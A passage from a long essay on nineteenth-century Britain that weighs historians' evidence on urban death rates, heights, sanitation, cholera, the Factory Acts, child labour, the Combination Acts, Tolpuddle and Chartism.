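| Average of seven towns | 33 | 33 | 33 | 39 |

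The average, which also includes Newcastle and Sheffield, shows no temporary crisis in the 1840s. Bradford, a fast-growing textile town, did better around 1840 than the old port of Bristol. Liverpool and Manchester did much worse than the others, which gives Szreter and Mooney some support. But no one can check whether large English towns got worse between the 1820s and the 1830s, because there are no comparable figures before 1838.

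Towns had been even deadlier before the factories. In mid-eighteenth-century London, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday, compared with 241 in Liverpool in the 1850s. *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600–1870* (Davenport, 2021) reports a life expectancy of 21 years for London Quakers in 1700–49, although they were fairly well off. Town children's chances of survival improved greatly between about 1750 and 1820. Inoculation and then vaccination against smallpox helped, and changes in how mothers fed their babies probably did too.

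National life expectancy then hardly changed from about 1820 to 1870. The historian Robert Woods saw this as more encouraging than it appears, because people were moving to towns, where lives were shorter. If people live 45 years on average in the country and 30 in towns, a rise in the share living in towns from 30% to 60% lowers the national average from 40.5 years to 36, even though neither place has become less healthy. England's population moved into towns on roughly this scale between 1801 and 1861 without any such fall.

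### Young children and scarlet fever

Deaths rose among children aged one to four. Davenport compared eight parishes in 1825–37 with the larger registration districts around them in 1838–44. On average, the number of one-year-olds who died before their fifth birthday rose from 76 to 96 per 1,000. It rose from 85 to 119 around Shepshed, an industrial village in Leicestershire, but also from 48 to 86 around Morchard Bishop, a remote farming parish in Devon. The parishes and districts covered different areas, though most districts had population densities similar to those of their parishes.

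Young children also died in greater numbers in Paris, Marseilles and rural Sweden in the middle of the century, and in Stockholm, which was barely growing. Overall death rates rose in New York and Boston. English town councils cannot have caused these increases abroad. Davenport suggests that a more dangerous strain of scarlet fever, a bacterial infection that mainly killed young children, spread from port to port and then inland. Before 1830, doctors had seen many cases but few deaths. The disease caused about 15% of deaths at ages one to four in England and Wales in the 1860s, and under 4% in the 1880s.

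Scarlet fever fits the timing and the ages very well, but it probably explains only part of the rise. The extra 20 deaths per 1,000 in Davenport's eight places made up about a fifth of all deaths at those ages in 1838–44. In Manchester, Glasgow and Perth, the towns with early records of causes, scarlet fever accounted for only 7 to 9%. Davenport accepts that other causes contributed. The cut in poor relief after 1834 was probably one of them in the English countryside.

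### Coal smoke

Industry harmed health more directly through smoke. No one measured air pollution at the time, so Beach and Hanlon (2018), in *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy*, estimated it for 581 districts covering England and Wales. They used the number of people in each industry in 1851 and the coal each industry burned per worker.

Beach and Hanlon compared places just downwind of the main coal-burning areas with similar places just upwind, and found higher death rates downwind. They made this comparison because smoky districts might have had high death rates due to poverty or overcrowding. They estimate that industrial coal explains about a third of the difference in death rates between town and country in the 1850s. According to the Economic History Society's *Effects of coal-based air pollution on mortality rates* (2018), industrial coal shortened life expectancy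 by more than 5% in the most polluted cities, such as Manchester, Sheffield and Birmingham. In Manchester that would be about a year and a half.

This is compatible with Davenport's findings. Smoke helps explain why towns were less healthy than villages, and scarlet fever helps explain why children's death rates rose in both.

### Were people getting shorter?

Children grow less if they eat too little, work hard or are often ill, so adult height reflects conditions in childhood. In *Height, Health, and History* (1990), Floud, Wachter and Gregory used the records of soldiers, marines and poor London boys whom a charity sent to sea. They found that men born around the middle of the nineteenth century were shorter than men born in the 1820s. In *Optimists or pessimists?* (2008), Cinnirella found a much longer decline, from 1740 to 1865, with a partial recovery only among men born between 1805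 and 1814. He suggests that enclosure and the loss of cottage industry explain part of the decline.

The dates only partly support a link between falling heights and the loss of cottage work. Heights were already falling a generation before the spinning jenny, so machines cannot have started the decline. They may have prolonged it, since children probably ate less once their mothers lost their spinning work.

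A more basic problem is that the British army relied on volunteers. *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* (Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz, 2017) argues that taller men tended to be healthier and more productive, so they had better civilian jobs to choose from when the economy grew. Suppose half of all men are 172 cm tall and half are 168 cm, and the army recruits ten of each. The average recruit is 170 cm tall. If better jobs then keep six of the tall men away, the average drops to about 169 cm, even though heights in the population haven't changed.

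Bodenhorn and his co-authors collected 169 sets of height records from around the world. Average height fell by at least a centimetre in some decade in more than half of the volunteer samples, but in only 20% of the samples from countries that measured nearly all young men for conscription. They describe a further test in the World Economic Forum's *Did the industrial revolution make people shorter?*. Men born in the same year who enlist at 23 and at 24 should have the same average height, because both groups have stopped growing. In many of the standard sources their average heights differ, so the kind of man who enlisted must have changed from year to year.

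This casts doubt on the British decline but does not show that heights rose. Selection can also hide a decline. Men born between 1805 and 1814 turned 20 between 1825 and 1834, when many farming parishes had too little work. The army may have attracted taller men than usual in those years, which could explain some of the recovery Cinnirella found.

Militia lists from Dorset avoid the problem. In 1798 and 1799, parish constables there listed men aged 18 to 45 for the militia, a part-time force chosen by ballot, and recorded their heights. *Height and health in late eighteenth-century England* (Jaadla, Shaw-Taylor and Davenport, 2020) studied 6,753 of these men. The married men, most of whom had finished growing, were about as tall as older army recruits, so the army records may be fairly reliable for that date, though they could still mislead about later changes.

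The height gap between classes is much clearer than the trend over time. *Living standards and inequality in the Industrial Revolution* (Blum and McLaughlin, 2019) compares students at Edinburgh University in the 1830s with working-class boys. At 15, the students were nearly 14 cm taller than boys who went to sea. Boys from Manchester and Stockport were shorter still, whether or not they worked in factories. The average Manchester boy was shorter than about 97% of healthy boys of his age today.

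### What this says about displaced workers

None of these studies follows people who had lost their trades. The death statistics cover everyone in a district, and an army record does not show whether a recruit's mother had earned money by spinning. National estimates of diet, such as those in *Diet, Health and Work Intensity in England and Wales, 1700–1914* (Harris, Floud and colleagues, 2010), do not show what displaced families ate either.

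Displaced workers' earnings suggest that many went hungry. Manchester's handloom weavers, for example, could hardly have fed their children properly in the slump of 1837. But the poor did not always die young. Jaadla and her co-authors cite research on the early nineteenth century in which labourers' children had good chances of survival even though their fathers were the poorest group studied.

Where displaced workers lived may have mattered as much as what they earned. In 1838–44, 274 of every 1,000 one-year-olds in Manchester died before the age of five, three times the rate around Morchard Bishop. Families that left for the mills probably had more to eat than former spinners who stayed in their villages, but they faced a much greater risk of losing a child.

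### Chadwick's report of 1842

Edwin Chadwick, who had helped to write the Poor Law report of 1834, took up public health because disease raised the cost of poor relief. When a labourer died of fever, the parish often had to support his widow and children. Chadwick's *Report on the Sanitary Condition of the Labouring Population* (1842) argued that clean streets, drains and water would cost less than the disease they prevented. Its best-known figures are the average ages at death by class in Manchester and in Rutland, a small farming county.

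| Families of | Manchester | Rutland |
|---|---|---|
| Professional people and gentry | 38 | 52 |
| Tradesmen (in Rutland, also farmers) | 20 | 41 |
| Mechanics and labourers | 17 | 38 |

A labourer's family in Rutland thus appeared to live as long as a gentleman's in Manchester. The figures exaggerate the difference between the two places, because average age at death also depends on how many children a place has. If ten infants die at the age of one and ten adults at 60, the average is 30.5. A town with twice as many infants and the same risk of death at each age would have twenty infant deaths for every ten adult ones, and an average of under 21. Manchester was full of young families, so the 17 years for its labourers was not their life expectancy, although Chadwick was right that where people lived mattered a great deal.

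Like most medical writers of his time, Chadwick thought the smell of rotting waste caused disease. He wanted water to carry sewage out of towns quickly and considered the pollution of rivers a minor evil in comparison. But many towns took their drinking water from those rivers. London had allowed houses to connect their drains to the sewers since 1815, and its new flush toilets emptied into the Thames, which also supplied much of its piped water.

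### Cholera as a test of the water

Cholera, which spreads mainly through water contaminated with sewage, first reached Britain in 1831. It killed about 22,000 people in England and Wales in 1831–32, 53,000 in 1848–49, 20,000 in 1853–54 and 14,000 in 1866. Infant diarrhoea was a greater danger over the years, but cholera caused more panic because it was new and killed healthy adults.

Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor (2018), in *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866*, used the epidemics to find out which towns had the dirtiest water. Across 307 towns in 1848–49, cholera was no worse where the population had grown fastest, contrary to what Szreter's account of the new industrial towns would predict. Ports and towns on navigable rivers suffered most, along with mining towns such as Merthyr Tydfil. In textile towns, the odds of a serious outbreak were only about a third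 of those in otherwise similar towns. Many textile towns took their water from clean Pennine streams, which mill owners also needed for making cloth. Birmingham, with about 250,000 people and plenty of springs and wells, almost escaped cholera.

Some sanitary improvements made health worse. Hull had little piped water in 1832 and suffered moderately from cholera. In about 1844 a new waterworks began to draw water from the tidal river that also received the town's sewage. Hull was better drained by 1849, but cholera killed far more people there that year than in 1832.

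Cholera is a good indicator of a town's water quality, but not of its other conditions. Infant diarrhoea, which also spreads through food, flies and dirty hands, stayed common in the northern towns until about 1900. Szreter may therefore have been right about housing and waste removal in places where he was wrong about water.

### The Public Health Acts of 1848 and 1875

Parliament passed the first Public Health Act in August 1848, as cholera was again approaching Britain. It created a General Board of Health in London, with Chadwick as a member. A town could have a local board, responsible for sewers, water and street cleaning, if a tenth of its ratepayers asked for one. The General Board could also impose one where the yearly death rate was above 23 per 1,000. Many ratepayers resented the cost and the interference from London. Chadwick lost his post in 1854, and the government abolished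 the General Board in 1858.

Towns could also ask Parliament for local Acts, and some of the large industrial towns were among the first to take over and modernise their water supplies. Cholera reached many parts of the country in 1866, but the death toll was low, which suggests that water was already cleaner by then. Better isolation of the sick and stricter quarantine of ships probably also helped to limit deaths.

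The Public Health Act of 1875 combined many earlier laws and made much of this work compulsory. By then every part of England and Wales outside London had a sanitary authority, which had to appoint a medical officer and provide sewers. The authorities could borrow up to twice the yearly taxable value of the property in their district and take up to sixty years to repay.

Long, low-interest loans mattered because councillors needed the approval of the ratepayers whose money they spent. At 4% interest, a £60,000 sewer would cost a town about £3,470 a year over thirty years but only £2,650 over sixty. At 5%, the sixty-year loan would cost about £3,170 a year. Harris and Hinde (2019), in *Sanitary investment and mortality decline*, trace such borrowing from 1817 to 1914, covering loans approved by central health departments and by local Acts.

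### How many deaths did the spending prevent?

Chapman (2019), in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline, 1861–1900*, compared changes in towns' infrastructure investment with changes in their death rates, and estimated that investment explained about 30% of the fall in urban mortality over those years. This estimate could be too low if towns spent more when their health was getting worse, because the spending would then look less effective. When Chapman used each town's earlier investment to predict its current investment, the estimate rose to as much as 60%.

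The higher figure is less certain because a prosperous town could afford both sewers and better food, and its earlier spending might also reflect that prosperity. Chapman also found that investment reduced deaths from airborne diseases, which sewers do not obviously prevent. Paving and slum clearance may have helped, or the estimate may include some of the benefits of rising incomes.

Measuring the investment is difficult as well. An earlier version of the study, Chapman (2017), measured it by each town's unpaid loans, but a sewer still works after the town has paid for it. *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* (Aidt, Davenport and Gray, 2022) instead added up what towns had spent on the works. It found a strong link between sewers and lower death rates after 1880. The size of the link depended on how much a town had also spent on water, as expected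 if sewers need water to flush them.

Much of the improvement in health had causes other than sanitary reform. Deaths from scarlet fever fell by about 90% between the 1860s and the 1900s, in crowded and thinly populated districts alike, so drains can hardly have been responsible. Smoke made health worse. Hanlon, in *Pollution and Mortality in the 19th Century*, estimates that the growth of industrial coal use between 1851 and 1900 reduced life expectancy by at least 0.57 years.

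Babies' chances of survival improved very little before 1900. In Manchester, 200 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday in the 1860s and 211 in the 1890s, while the death rate at ages one to four fell by about a quarter. Davenport and her co-authors think that English babies rarely drank untreated water, so cleaner supplies did little to protect them.

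## The Factory Acts and the ten-hour day

For most of the nineteenth century, Parliament refused to set wages for adult workers or limit the machines that displaced them. Most MPs thought that grown men should make their own bargains with employers, but they found this harder to argue for a nine-year-old child. From 1802 Parliament limited the hours of some children in textile mills, and by 1847 it had set limits for teenagers and women too. These laws did not limit men's hours, although many of the men who campaigned for them expected their own working day to become shorter too.

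| Act | Workplaces | Minimum age | Longest working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Cotton and other mills | None | 12 hours for apprentices |
| 1819 | Cotton mills | 9 | 12 hours under 16 |
| 1833 | Most textile mills with powered machinery | 9 | 9 hours under 13 (48 a week); 12 hours at 13 to 17 |
| 1842 | Mines | 10 for boys underground; no women or girls | – |
| 1844 | Textile mills | 8 | Usually 6½ hours under 13; 12 hours at 13 to 17 and for women |
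| 1847 | Textile mills | 8 | 10 hours at 13 to 17 and for women |

### How machines drew children into the mills

Children had always worked on farms and in cottages, but machines gave employers new reasons to hire them. The economist Carolyn Tuttle explains that machines reduced much skilled work to simple tasks, and that managers thought children obedient and unlikely to form unions. Displacement also made families more dependent on children's wages, since a weaver whose pay collapsed or whose wife lost her spinning work might have no other income. In 1833 children under 13 made up roughly 10 to 20% of the workers in cotton, wool, flax and silk mills.

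Some adults saw these children as competition. In 1831 a public meeting in Leeds resolved that shorter hours for the young would create jobs for men who were "willing and ready to work" but idle while girls worked 12 to 16 hours a day. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) reprints the resolution.

The mills employed only a small share of the country's working children. In the 1851 census, about 15% of children aged 8 to 12 had an occupation, and 7% of those worked in cotton (You and Tertzakian, *Child labour and industrialization*, 2025). Far more worked on farms or as servants, sellers and messengers, and the early Factory Acts did not cover them.

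### Laws without inspectors, 1802–1831

The first country mills relied heavily on parish apprentices, pauper children who received food, clothes and lodging but no wages. The Factory Act 1802 limited their work to twelve hours a day, excluding meals, and banned night work. Employers had to teach apprentices reading, writing or arithmetic in working hours for the first four years of their apprenticeship. Employers also had to give each apprentice a new suit of clothes every year and put no more than two in a bed.

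Local magistrates were to appoint two visitors, usually a magistrate and a clergyman, to inspect the mills. The visitors often knew the owners, according to an online history by UK Parliament. An owner who broke the rules risked a fine of only £2 to £5.

Once steam allowed mills to move into towns, owners could hire local children who lived with their parents. The Act of 1819 covered these children, but only in cotton mills. Parliament amended the Act in 1825 and again in 1831, when it extended the twelve-hour limit to everyone under 18.

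None of these Acts had an effective means of enforcement. Informers could claim half the fine, but outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so the informer had to be a worker. Witnesses told Parliament that anyone who gave evidence against a master could not find another job in the district.

Many workers also had reasons to keep quiet. Mule spinners hired and paid the piecers, the children who joined broken threads. In seventy Lancashire mills, other workers employed about half of those under 18. One witness described how a spinner with three piecers would send them out one at a time and make the other two do the work of three. Each child stayed within the legal hours, while the spinner worked an extra hour or more.

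Even employers who disliked long hours found it hard to shorten them alone. Charles Turner Thackrah, a Leeds doctor, described in 1831 how one manufacturer with urgent orders had taken five minutes off the dinner hour. Other mills copied him, the cut grew to ten minutes, and workers were soon eating breakfast at their machines. Because the extra work lowered the price of cloth, a mill owner who restored the break would lose money. Thackrah concluded that only a law could shorten the day.

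### The ten-hour campaign

In September 1830 Richard Oastler, a Tory from near Huddersfield, stayed with a Yorkshire manufacturer who told him about the children in the local mills. Oastler began writing to the *Leeds Mercury* about "Yorkshire Slavery". Woollen and worsted mills had no limits on hours, and in Bradford children worked thirteen hours with one half-hour break. An opponent who replied accepted his figures but thought the work was light and good training.

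Workers and their supporters formed short-time committees across the textile districts to campaign for a ten-hour day. The committees brought together Tories, Radicals and, later, Chartists. In December 1831 Michael Sadler, a Tory MP, introduced a bill to limit everyone under 18 to ten hours' work a day, or eight on Saturdays. He argued that even adult labourers were often at an employer's mercy, so children could hardly bargain freely.

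The Commons sent Sadler's bill to a select committee, which he chaired. Hutchins and Harrison consider its report one of the most valuable collections of evidence on industrial conditions. But Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, cites an account of how campaigners chose and coached the witnesses. Even Friedrich Engels, a fierce critic of the mill owners, rejected the report as biased.

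The manufacturers demanded a new inquiry, and a royal commission toured the mills in 1833. Workers distrusted it because they thought its members favoured the owners. Within about two months, the commission reported that children commonly worked as long as adults, often harming their health and education. It concluded that children were not "free agents" and that Parliament should intervene. Its findings are more convincing than the testimony of Sadler's witnesses because employers had asked for the inquiry.

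Edward Tufnell, one of the commission's investigators, scorned the adult workers' motives, saying that none of the witnesses he heard supported the ten-hour bill out of humanity and that spinners themselves committed whatever cruelties took place. The men did have their own interest in the bill. A mill drove all its machines from one engine, so if the children went home after ten hours, the men might have to stop too. John Doherty, the spinners' leader, said openly that men had as much right to protection for their labour as masters had for their machines. But men who wanted a shorter day for themselves could also worry about their children.

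Macmillan's textbook chapter *Working Families and Children* suggests that adults protested on their children's behalf only when new technology threatened to put impersonal managers in charge. This may be true of some places, but it does not fit Lancashire well, because spinners there still employed many of the children themselves.

Sadler lost his seat at the end of 1832, and Lord Ashley, a Tory who later became the Earl of Shaftesbury, took over the campaign in Parliament. Many Tory landowners could support shorter hours in mills at little cost to themselves, and they resented the manufacturers' attacks on the Corn Laws. Some probably voted for the ten-hour bill in 1847 in revenge for the repeal of those laws the year before. Manufacturers were divided. John Fielden, who replaced Ashley as leader in 1846, owned cotton mills, and in 1831 some large manufacturers had wanted stricter enforcement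 to stop their smaller neighbours from working longer hours.

### Four inspectors for 4,000 mills

The government passed its own bill, the *Factories Act 1833*, instead of the ten-hour bill. The Act covered wool, flax and silk mills as well as cotton, though silk mills could still employ children under nine. By 1836 it limited all children under 13 to 48 hours a week in most textile mills. They also had to attend school for two hours a day, six days a week, and bring a signed voucher to the mill every Monday. Parliament provided no money for the schools.

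Because most people had no official birth record, a surgeon had to certify that a child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old. Parents who needed the wages often overstated their children's ages.

The Act's main innovation was to appoint four government inspectors. An inspector could enter a mill whenever it was running, day or night. He could question anyone on oath, make rules that owners had to follow, and try and fine offenders himself. Fines ranged from £1 to £20, although he could reduce or waive them if the offence was not deliberate. Unlike the earlier visitors, he did not depend on the goodwill of local owners, nor did he risk his livelihood by reporting an offence, as a worker who informed on his master did.

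Hutchins and Harrison give much of the credit for this system to Edwin Chadwick, who sat on the commission and favoured central administration, as he did in poor relief and public health. Ashley's bill had relied instead on heavier fines and prison for repeat offenders, which would have done little good if nobody dared to complain.

Four inspectors could not watch every mill. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* puts the number of mills at 4,000 and reports widespread evasion. An inspector who visited one mill every working day would have needed more than three years to see his share of 1,000. But the inspectors reported to the government twice a year, so ministers learned how owners were evading the law.

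At first the inspectors tended to defer to leading employers, according to the history blog post *Factory reform in 1840s revised version* (richardjohnbr, 2011). Public agitation pushed them to be more independent, and in 1840 the inspector Leonard Horner was pressing for changes to make the existing law work.

The Act disappointed the ten-hour campaigners because a mill could employ two sets of children, each for part of the day, while everyone else worked as long as before.

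### Mines, women and the Act of 1847

In 1842 about a third of the underground workers in coal mines were under 18. That year's Mines Act banned all women and girls, and boys under ten, from working underground, and boys under 15 from operating machinery, according to a Royal Geographical Society timeline. Women who had worked underground lost those jobs because of the Act. Mining commissioners later reported fewer young children below ground, but older boys remained. The industry employed 37,300 boys under 15 in 1851 and 45,100 in 1861.

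The Factory Act of 1844 cut children's hours further but lowered the minimum age from nine to eight. An inspector quoted in Spartacus Educational's *1844 Factory Act* explained that a child under 13 could work six and a half hours in either the morning or the afternoon, or ten hours on alternate days. Children who worked part of the day and attended school for three hours became known as half-timers. Owners also had to fence dangerous machinery.

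The *Factories Act 1844* took away the inspectors' power to try cases and make general rules. In return, it let them appoint the surgeons who certified children's ages, which made false certificates harder to obtain.

The same Act applied the twelve-hour limit to women. Parliament had abandoned, for women at least, the principle that adults should bargain for themselves. The limit mattered to men too, because few mills could run without women. At Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire in 1851, women and half-timers made up 59% of the workforce, without counting teenage boys.

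The Act of 1847 finally gave women and teenagers a ten-hour day, or 58 hours a week. Some owners responded with what Hutchins and Harrison call the false relay system. They sent these workers out and called them back at different times, so that the mill could run longer and an inspector could hardly tell how many hours anyone had worked. An Act of 1850 ended most of this by fixing the times of the working day, but it also made the day half an hour longer. According to My Learning's *Worsted Textiles in Bradford*, the ten-hour day did not return until 1874.

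### Did the owners of steam mills gain?

Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, argues that the Act of 1833 benefited the owners of large steam mills because it hurt their water-powered rivals. Water mills did employ more children, who made up 21% of their workers in 1835 by Nardinelli's cautious estimate, compared with 14% in steam mills. They also had to stop when the river flooded or ran low, and make up the time later. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, small water mills treated children worst and were already losing ground to steam. The manufacturers who urged the commission to appoint inspectors were mainly those who wanted other mills to cut their hours to match their own.

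But the Act allowed water mills to work extra hours after a stoppage, which is hard to explain if its purpose was to ruin them. Two large firms that had grown up on water power, Quarry Bank and the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, continued to employ many children. You and Tertzakian think large firms could more easily pay for schools and organise shifts of half-timers. The size of a mill may therefore have mattered more than its source of power. Some owners gained from the Act, but this does not prove that they were the reason Parliament acted, since the short-time committees were also putting pressure on it.

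### Did the Acts reduce child labour?

Nardinelli argues that children's share of textile jobs was already falling before 1833 because machines were improving and families were earning more. He concludes that the Factory Acts did not cause the long-term decline (quoted in Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the Day 4165*, 2023).

Nardinelli's figures from the inspectors' reports show children under 13 falling from 15.9% of textile factory workers in 1835 to 7.9% in 1838 and 6.8% in 1850. The sudden fall after 1835 is hard to explain without the Act, which the inspectors began to enforce at about that time. He estimates that even if every water mill had switched to steam, the share would have fallen only to about 14%. Better spinning machines also reduced the need for piecers, but mills took decades to adopt these machines. His argument is stronger for the long term, because children's share of the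 work rose again in the 1860s while the Acts were still in force.

You and Tertzakian doubt that the number of children fell as much as these reports suggest. Their evidence comes from Quarry Bank and the Strutt mills, the only two they could find with detailed records of child workers. The 1844 Act required mills to keep age certificates, which named each child's parents and home, and school registers, which show who was working in a given week. You and Tertzakian used these to look up the half-timers of March 1851 in that month's census.

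Of the 208 children, 184 were found in the census. It gave only 116 of them a job in cotton, and described nearly all the others as "scholar" or something similar. Parents were more likely to leave out the jobs of younger children, perhaps because they earned little and had only just started. A half-timer at Quarry Bank earned 1*s.* 3*d.* a week, half the starting pay for full-time work.

You and Tertzakian therefore multiplied the census count of children in cotton by one and a half. This gives 58,000 children under 13 in all textile work in 1851, or 72,000 if the census missed the same share of children in wool, flax and silk. The inspectors had counted 56,000 in textile factories in 1835 and 33,000 in 1838. The comparison is not exact, because the census also includes children who did textile work at home.

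Children's share of the workforce probably fell, even if their number did not. Tuttle reproduces inspectors' figures, apparently for cotton, that show the share falling by about two-thirds, from 13.4% in 1835 to 4.6% in 1850. But the corrected census has nearly 30,000 children in cotton, about 9% of the 331,000 factory workers that George Wood counted for 1850, so the true decline was probably about a third.

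Children's hours fell more clearly. If 56,000 children worked the old maximum of 69 hours a week in 1835, they worked a total of 3.9 million hours a week. At the half-time limit of 39 hours, 58,000 children would have worked 2.3 million hours a week in 1851, a fall of 41%. Even if there were 72,000 children in 1851, the total would have fallen by 27%. The actual fall was smaller because some mills broke the law, but the number of child workers alone doesn't show this effect of the Acts.

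You and Tertzakian also question whether better machines drove children out of the mills. Quarry Bank had modern equipment in 1851, and no half-timers worked on its throstles, which were improved water frames whose threads broke less often. But 16 half-timers wound yarn, 11 worked in the mule rooms and 9 prepared cotton for spinning. Machines had removed some children's tasks, while the growth of the mill had created others. At the Strutt mills, the number of children held steady from 1845 to 1860, and the largest fall came after that. But both firms were unusually large, and smaller mills may have given up child labour sooner.

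Jane Humphries used working-class autobiographies to study children in all trades. She found, as You and Tertzakian report, that child labour increased between the 1790s and the 1850s, and that the average age of starting work fell below ten. She attributes this partly to fathers who could not reliably support their families, which fits the experience of weavers and farm labourers. Autobiographies are few, though, and the people who wrote them may not have been typical. In *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution* (2000), Humphries doubts that Nardinelli's model of rational individual choice fits the decisions that sent young children to work.

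### School instead of work

Parliament extended factory law to many other industries in the 1860s. An Act of 1874 raised the minimum age in textile mills to ten as of 1875, but exempted children who had already started work. Nardinelli thinks this is why so many children began work in 1874. The Factory and Workshop Act of 1878 banned the employment of children under ten in factories and workshops generally.

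By then schooling had begun to limit child labour more widely. The Education Act of 1870 created elected school boards, which could build schools and require local children to attend. The Act of 1880 made attendance compulsory throughout England and Wales for children aged five to ten. Older children could still combine school with part-time work. Unlike a factory inspector, a school attendance officer could look for any absent child, including one scaring birds on a farm or minding a baby at home.

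The number of workers under 15 in textiles and dyeing fell by 18% between 1851 and 1871, from 241,500 to 198,300, and then by 29% to 141,500 in 1881. Rising wages probably contributed to the faster decline after 1871, since more parents could manage without their children's earnings. But Nardinelli credits compulsory schooling with ending the revival of child labour in the textile mills.

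## Trade unions, employment law and the vote

The Factory Acts left adult men to negotiate their own terms with employers, but other laws limited how they could do so. Workers could not lawfully combine to raise wages until 1824, and until 1875 they could go to prison for leaving a job before the agreed time. Most working men could not vote until 1867 or 1884.

### The Combination Acts

In 1799 London's master millwrights, whose workmen built and repaired machinery, asked Parliament to ban combinations of workers in their trade. According to The Peel Web, a history website, the MP William Wilberforce called for a law covering every trade, and the prime minister, William Pitt, introduced one. Parliament replaced Pitt's law in 1800 with a slightly milder Act.

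The Combination Act of 1800, which the Marxists Internet Archive reprints in shortened form, made it a crime for workers to agree among themselves to seek higher wages or shorter hours, or to attend a meeting for this purpose. Two magistrates could convict on the word of one witness and impose up to three months in jail, or two months with hard labour. Employers who combined to cut wages risked a £20 fine. When a dispute obstructed production, a magistrate could let employers hire people whom the old trade laws excluded. The Act also gave workers some protection, since employers could not judge cases from their own trade and either side could demand arbitration over pay.

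Older historians, including Sidney and Beatrice Webb and the Hammonds, described the years of the Combination Acts as a time of severe repression. Batt, in *United to Support but Not Combined to Injure*, sides with later historians who think the Acts did little to stop determined workers. Many employers would not prosecute, witnesses were hard to find, and anyone convicted could appeal. The millwrights, for example, had three societies in London in 1813, according to the engineer William Fairbairn, whom Burgess quotes in *Technological Change and the 1852 Lock-Out in the British Engineering Industry*. These societies let no member work for less than seven shillings a day.

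Employers also had stronger legal remedies than the Combination Acts. A conviction for criminal conspiracy could bring a longer sentence, and strikers who walked out without notice had broken their contracts. When ironworkers and colliers struck in Monmouthshire in 1822, local magistrates resolved to encourage prosecutions for breach of contract. E. P. Thompson argued that the Combination Acts helped employers even when few used them, because the threat remained. The Webbs thought the Acts mainly burdened workers in the new industries, while the old craft clubs largely escaped them. If so, the experience of London millwrights is a poor guide to the risks Lancashire weavers faced.

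Francis Place, a radical London tailor, and the MP Joseph Hume led the campaign to repeal the Combination Acts. Their support came mostly from skilled artisans, according to the encyclopedia entry *Repeal of Combination Acts*. In 1824 a select committee found that many workers had gone to prison for combining, but it found no employer punished for the same offence. It concluded that the laws had failed to prevent combinations and had made them more violent, according to *Resolutions of the Select Committee of the House of Commons*, reprinted by the Marxists Internet Archive. Parliament repealed the Acts that year.

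A wave of strikes followed, and manufacturers demanded new restrictions. Under the Act of 1825, extracted in *George IV: Statutes*, anyone who used violence, threats, "molesting" or "obstructing" to make people stop work or join a union could go to prison for three months. The same penalty applied to forcing an employer to limit apprentices or change how he ran his business. The Act exempted people who met only to settle their own wages and hours. Workers threatened by a machine could lawfully meet to ask for a higher piece rate, but the exemption did not cover a meeting about who should work the machine.

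In Glasgow, attackers threw acid at cotton spinners who worked during strikes, and one such attack blinded Neil McCallum, a dresser, in November 1822. Batt argues that violence sometimes won a dispute but delayed public acceptance of unions. However, the 1825 Act was worded so vaguely that magistrates could also punish strikers who had hurt nobody.

### The Tolpuddle convictions

Repeal gave little protection to six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset, who were tried in 1834. They had formed a union to raise their wages from seven shillings a week back to ten, according to Eurekapedia's *Chartism in 19th Century Britain*. Because the union was lawful, the men were prosecuted for the oath they had sworn when they joined. The prosecution relied on a 1797 Act against secret oaths, which Parliament had passed after mutinies in the navy. The judge sentenced each man to seven years' transportation.

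Unions organised large protests and petitions, and the government pardoned the men in 1836. But farm labourers had seen from the verdict, only a few years after the Swing riots, that organising peacefully could bring the same punishment as breaking machines. In the towns, many employers threatened to dismiss workers who would not sign "the document", a promise to leave the union. Eurekapedia suggests that the government's hostility encouraged these employers, although some had demanded such promises before the trial.

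### Chartism, 1838–1848

Chartism was a mass movement for the vote. Its name came from the People's Charter, which the London Working Men's Association published in May 1838. The Charter's six main points were votes for all men over 21, secret voting, constituencies of equal size, pay for MPs, no property requirement for MPs, and a general election every year.

The essay *Chartism* estimates that the movement had three million supporters at its height, in a population of about 18.5 million. Chartists sent Parliament national petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848. The first had about 1.3 million signatures and the second 3.3 million, but the Commons voted against hearing the petitioners' case, by 235 to 46 and then by 287 to 49. The organisers claimed almost six million signatures for the third petition, but parliamentary clerks counted fewer than two million, some of them obvious jokes.

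Historians used to explain Chartism mainly by hunger. The preacher Joseph Rayner Stephens had called the vote "a knife and fork question", and the petitions came in or near years of bad trade. Since the 1970s, historians such as Gareth Stedman Jones and Dorothy Thompson have taken the politics more seriously, pointing out that hunger alone does not explain why people demanded a secret ballot. The two explanations are compatible. Handloom weavers had spent thirty years asking Parliament for a minimum wage, and Parliament had refused while protecting landowners' grain prices, so the weavers had good reason to conclude that only a different Parliament would help.

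Displaced and badly paid hand workers were prominent in the Chartist movement in some places. In Braintree, an Essex silk town, twelve of the 26 local leaders whose trades are known were handloom weavers, as richardjohnbr (2007) reports in *Aspects of Chartism*. Silk weaving had lost less work to machines than cotton had, so their poverty had other causes too. Weavers could not have made up most of the movement's supporters, because too few were left by 1839. In rural Suffolk the known leaders were mostly artisans, such as tailors and a blacksmith, and no farm worker is on record as a speaker or official. The labourers who had lost their threshing work seem to have played little public part.

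The essay *Chartism* argues that textbooks often oversimplify by blaming the movement's failure on a split between supporters of "moral force" and "physical force". Even William Lovett, the best-known advocate of peaceful methods, thought people had a right to arm themselves in self-defence. A more important weakness was that Chartists could neither vote MPs out nor defeat the army. In November 1839 soldiers at Newport in South Wales shot dead about twenty men in an armed crowd. In the summer of 1842 a strike against wage cuts spread through the industrial districts, and many strikers adopted the Charter as a demand, but hunger and arrests soon drove them back to work.

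The Chartists also lacked the allies who had helped to win reform in 1832. Many middle-class men now had the vote and feared for their property. According to Lloyd's essay, also called *Chartism*, the government enrolled 85,000 special constables before the mass meeting on Kennington Common in London in April 1848. The meeting was peaceful, and the movement declined as trade improved. By 1918 Parliament had enacted, at least in substance, all six points except yearly elections.

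### The engineers' lock-out of 1852

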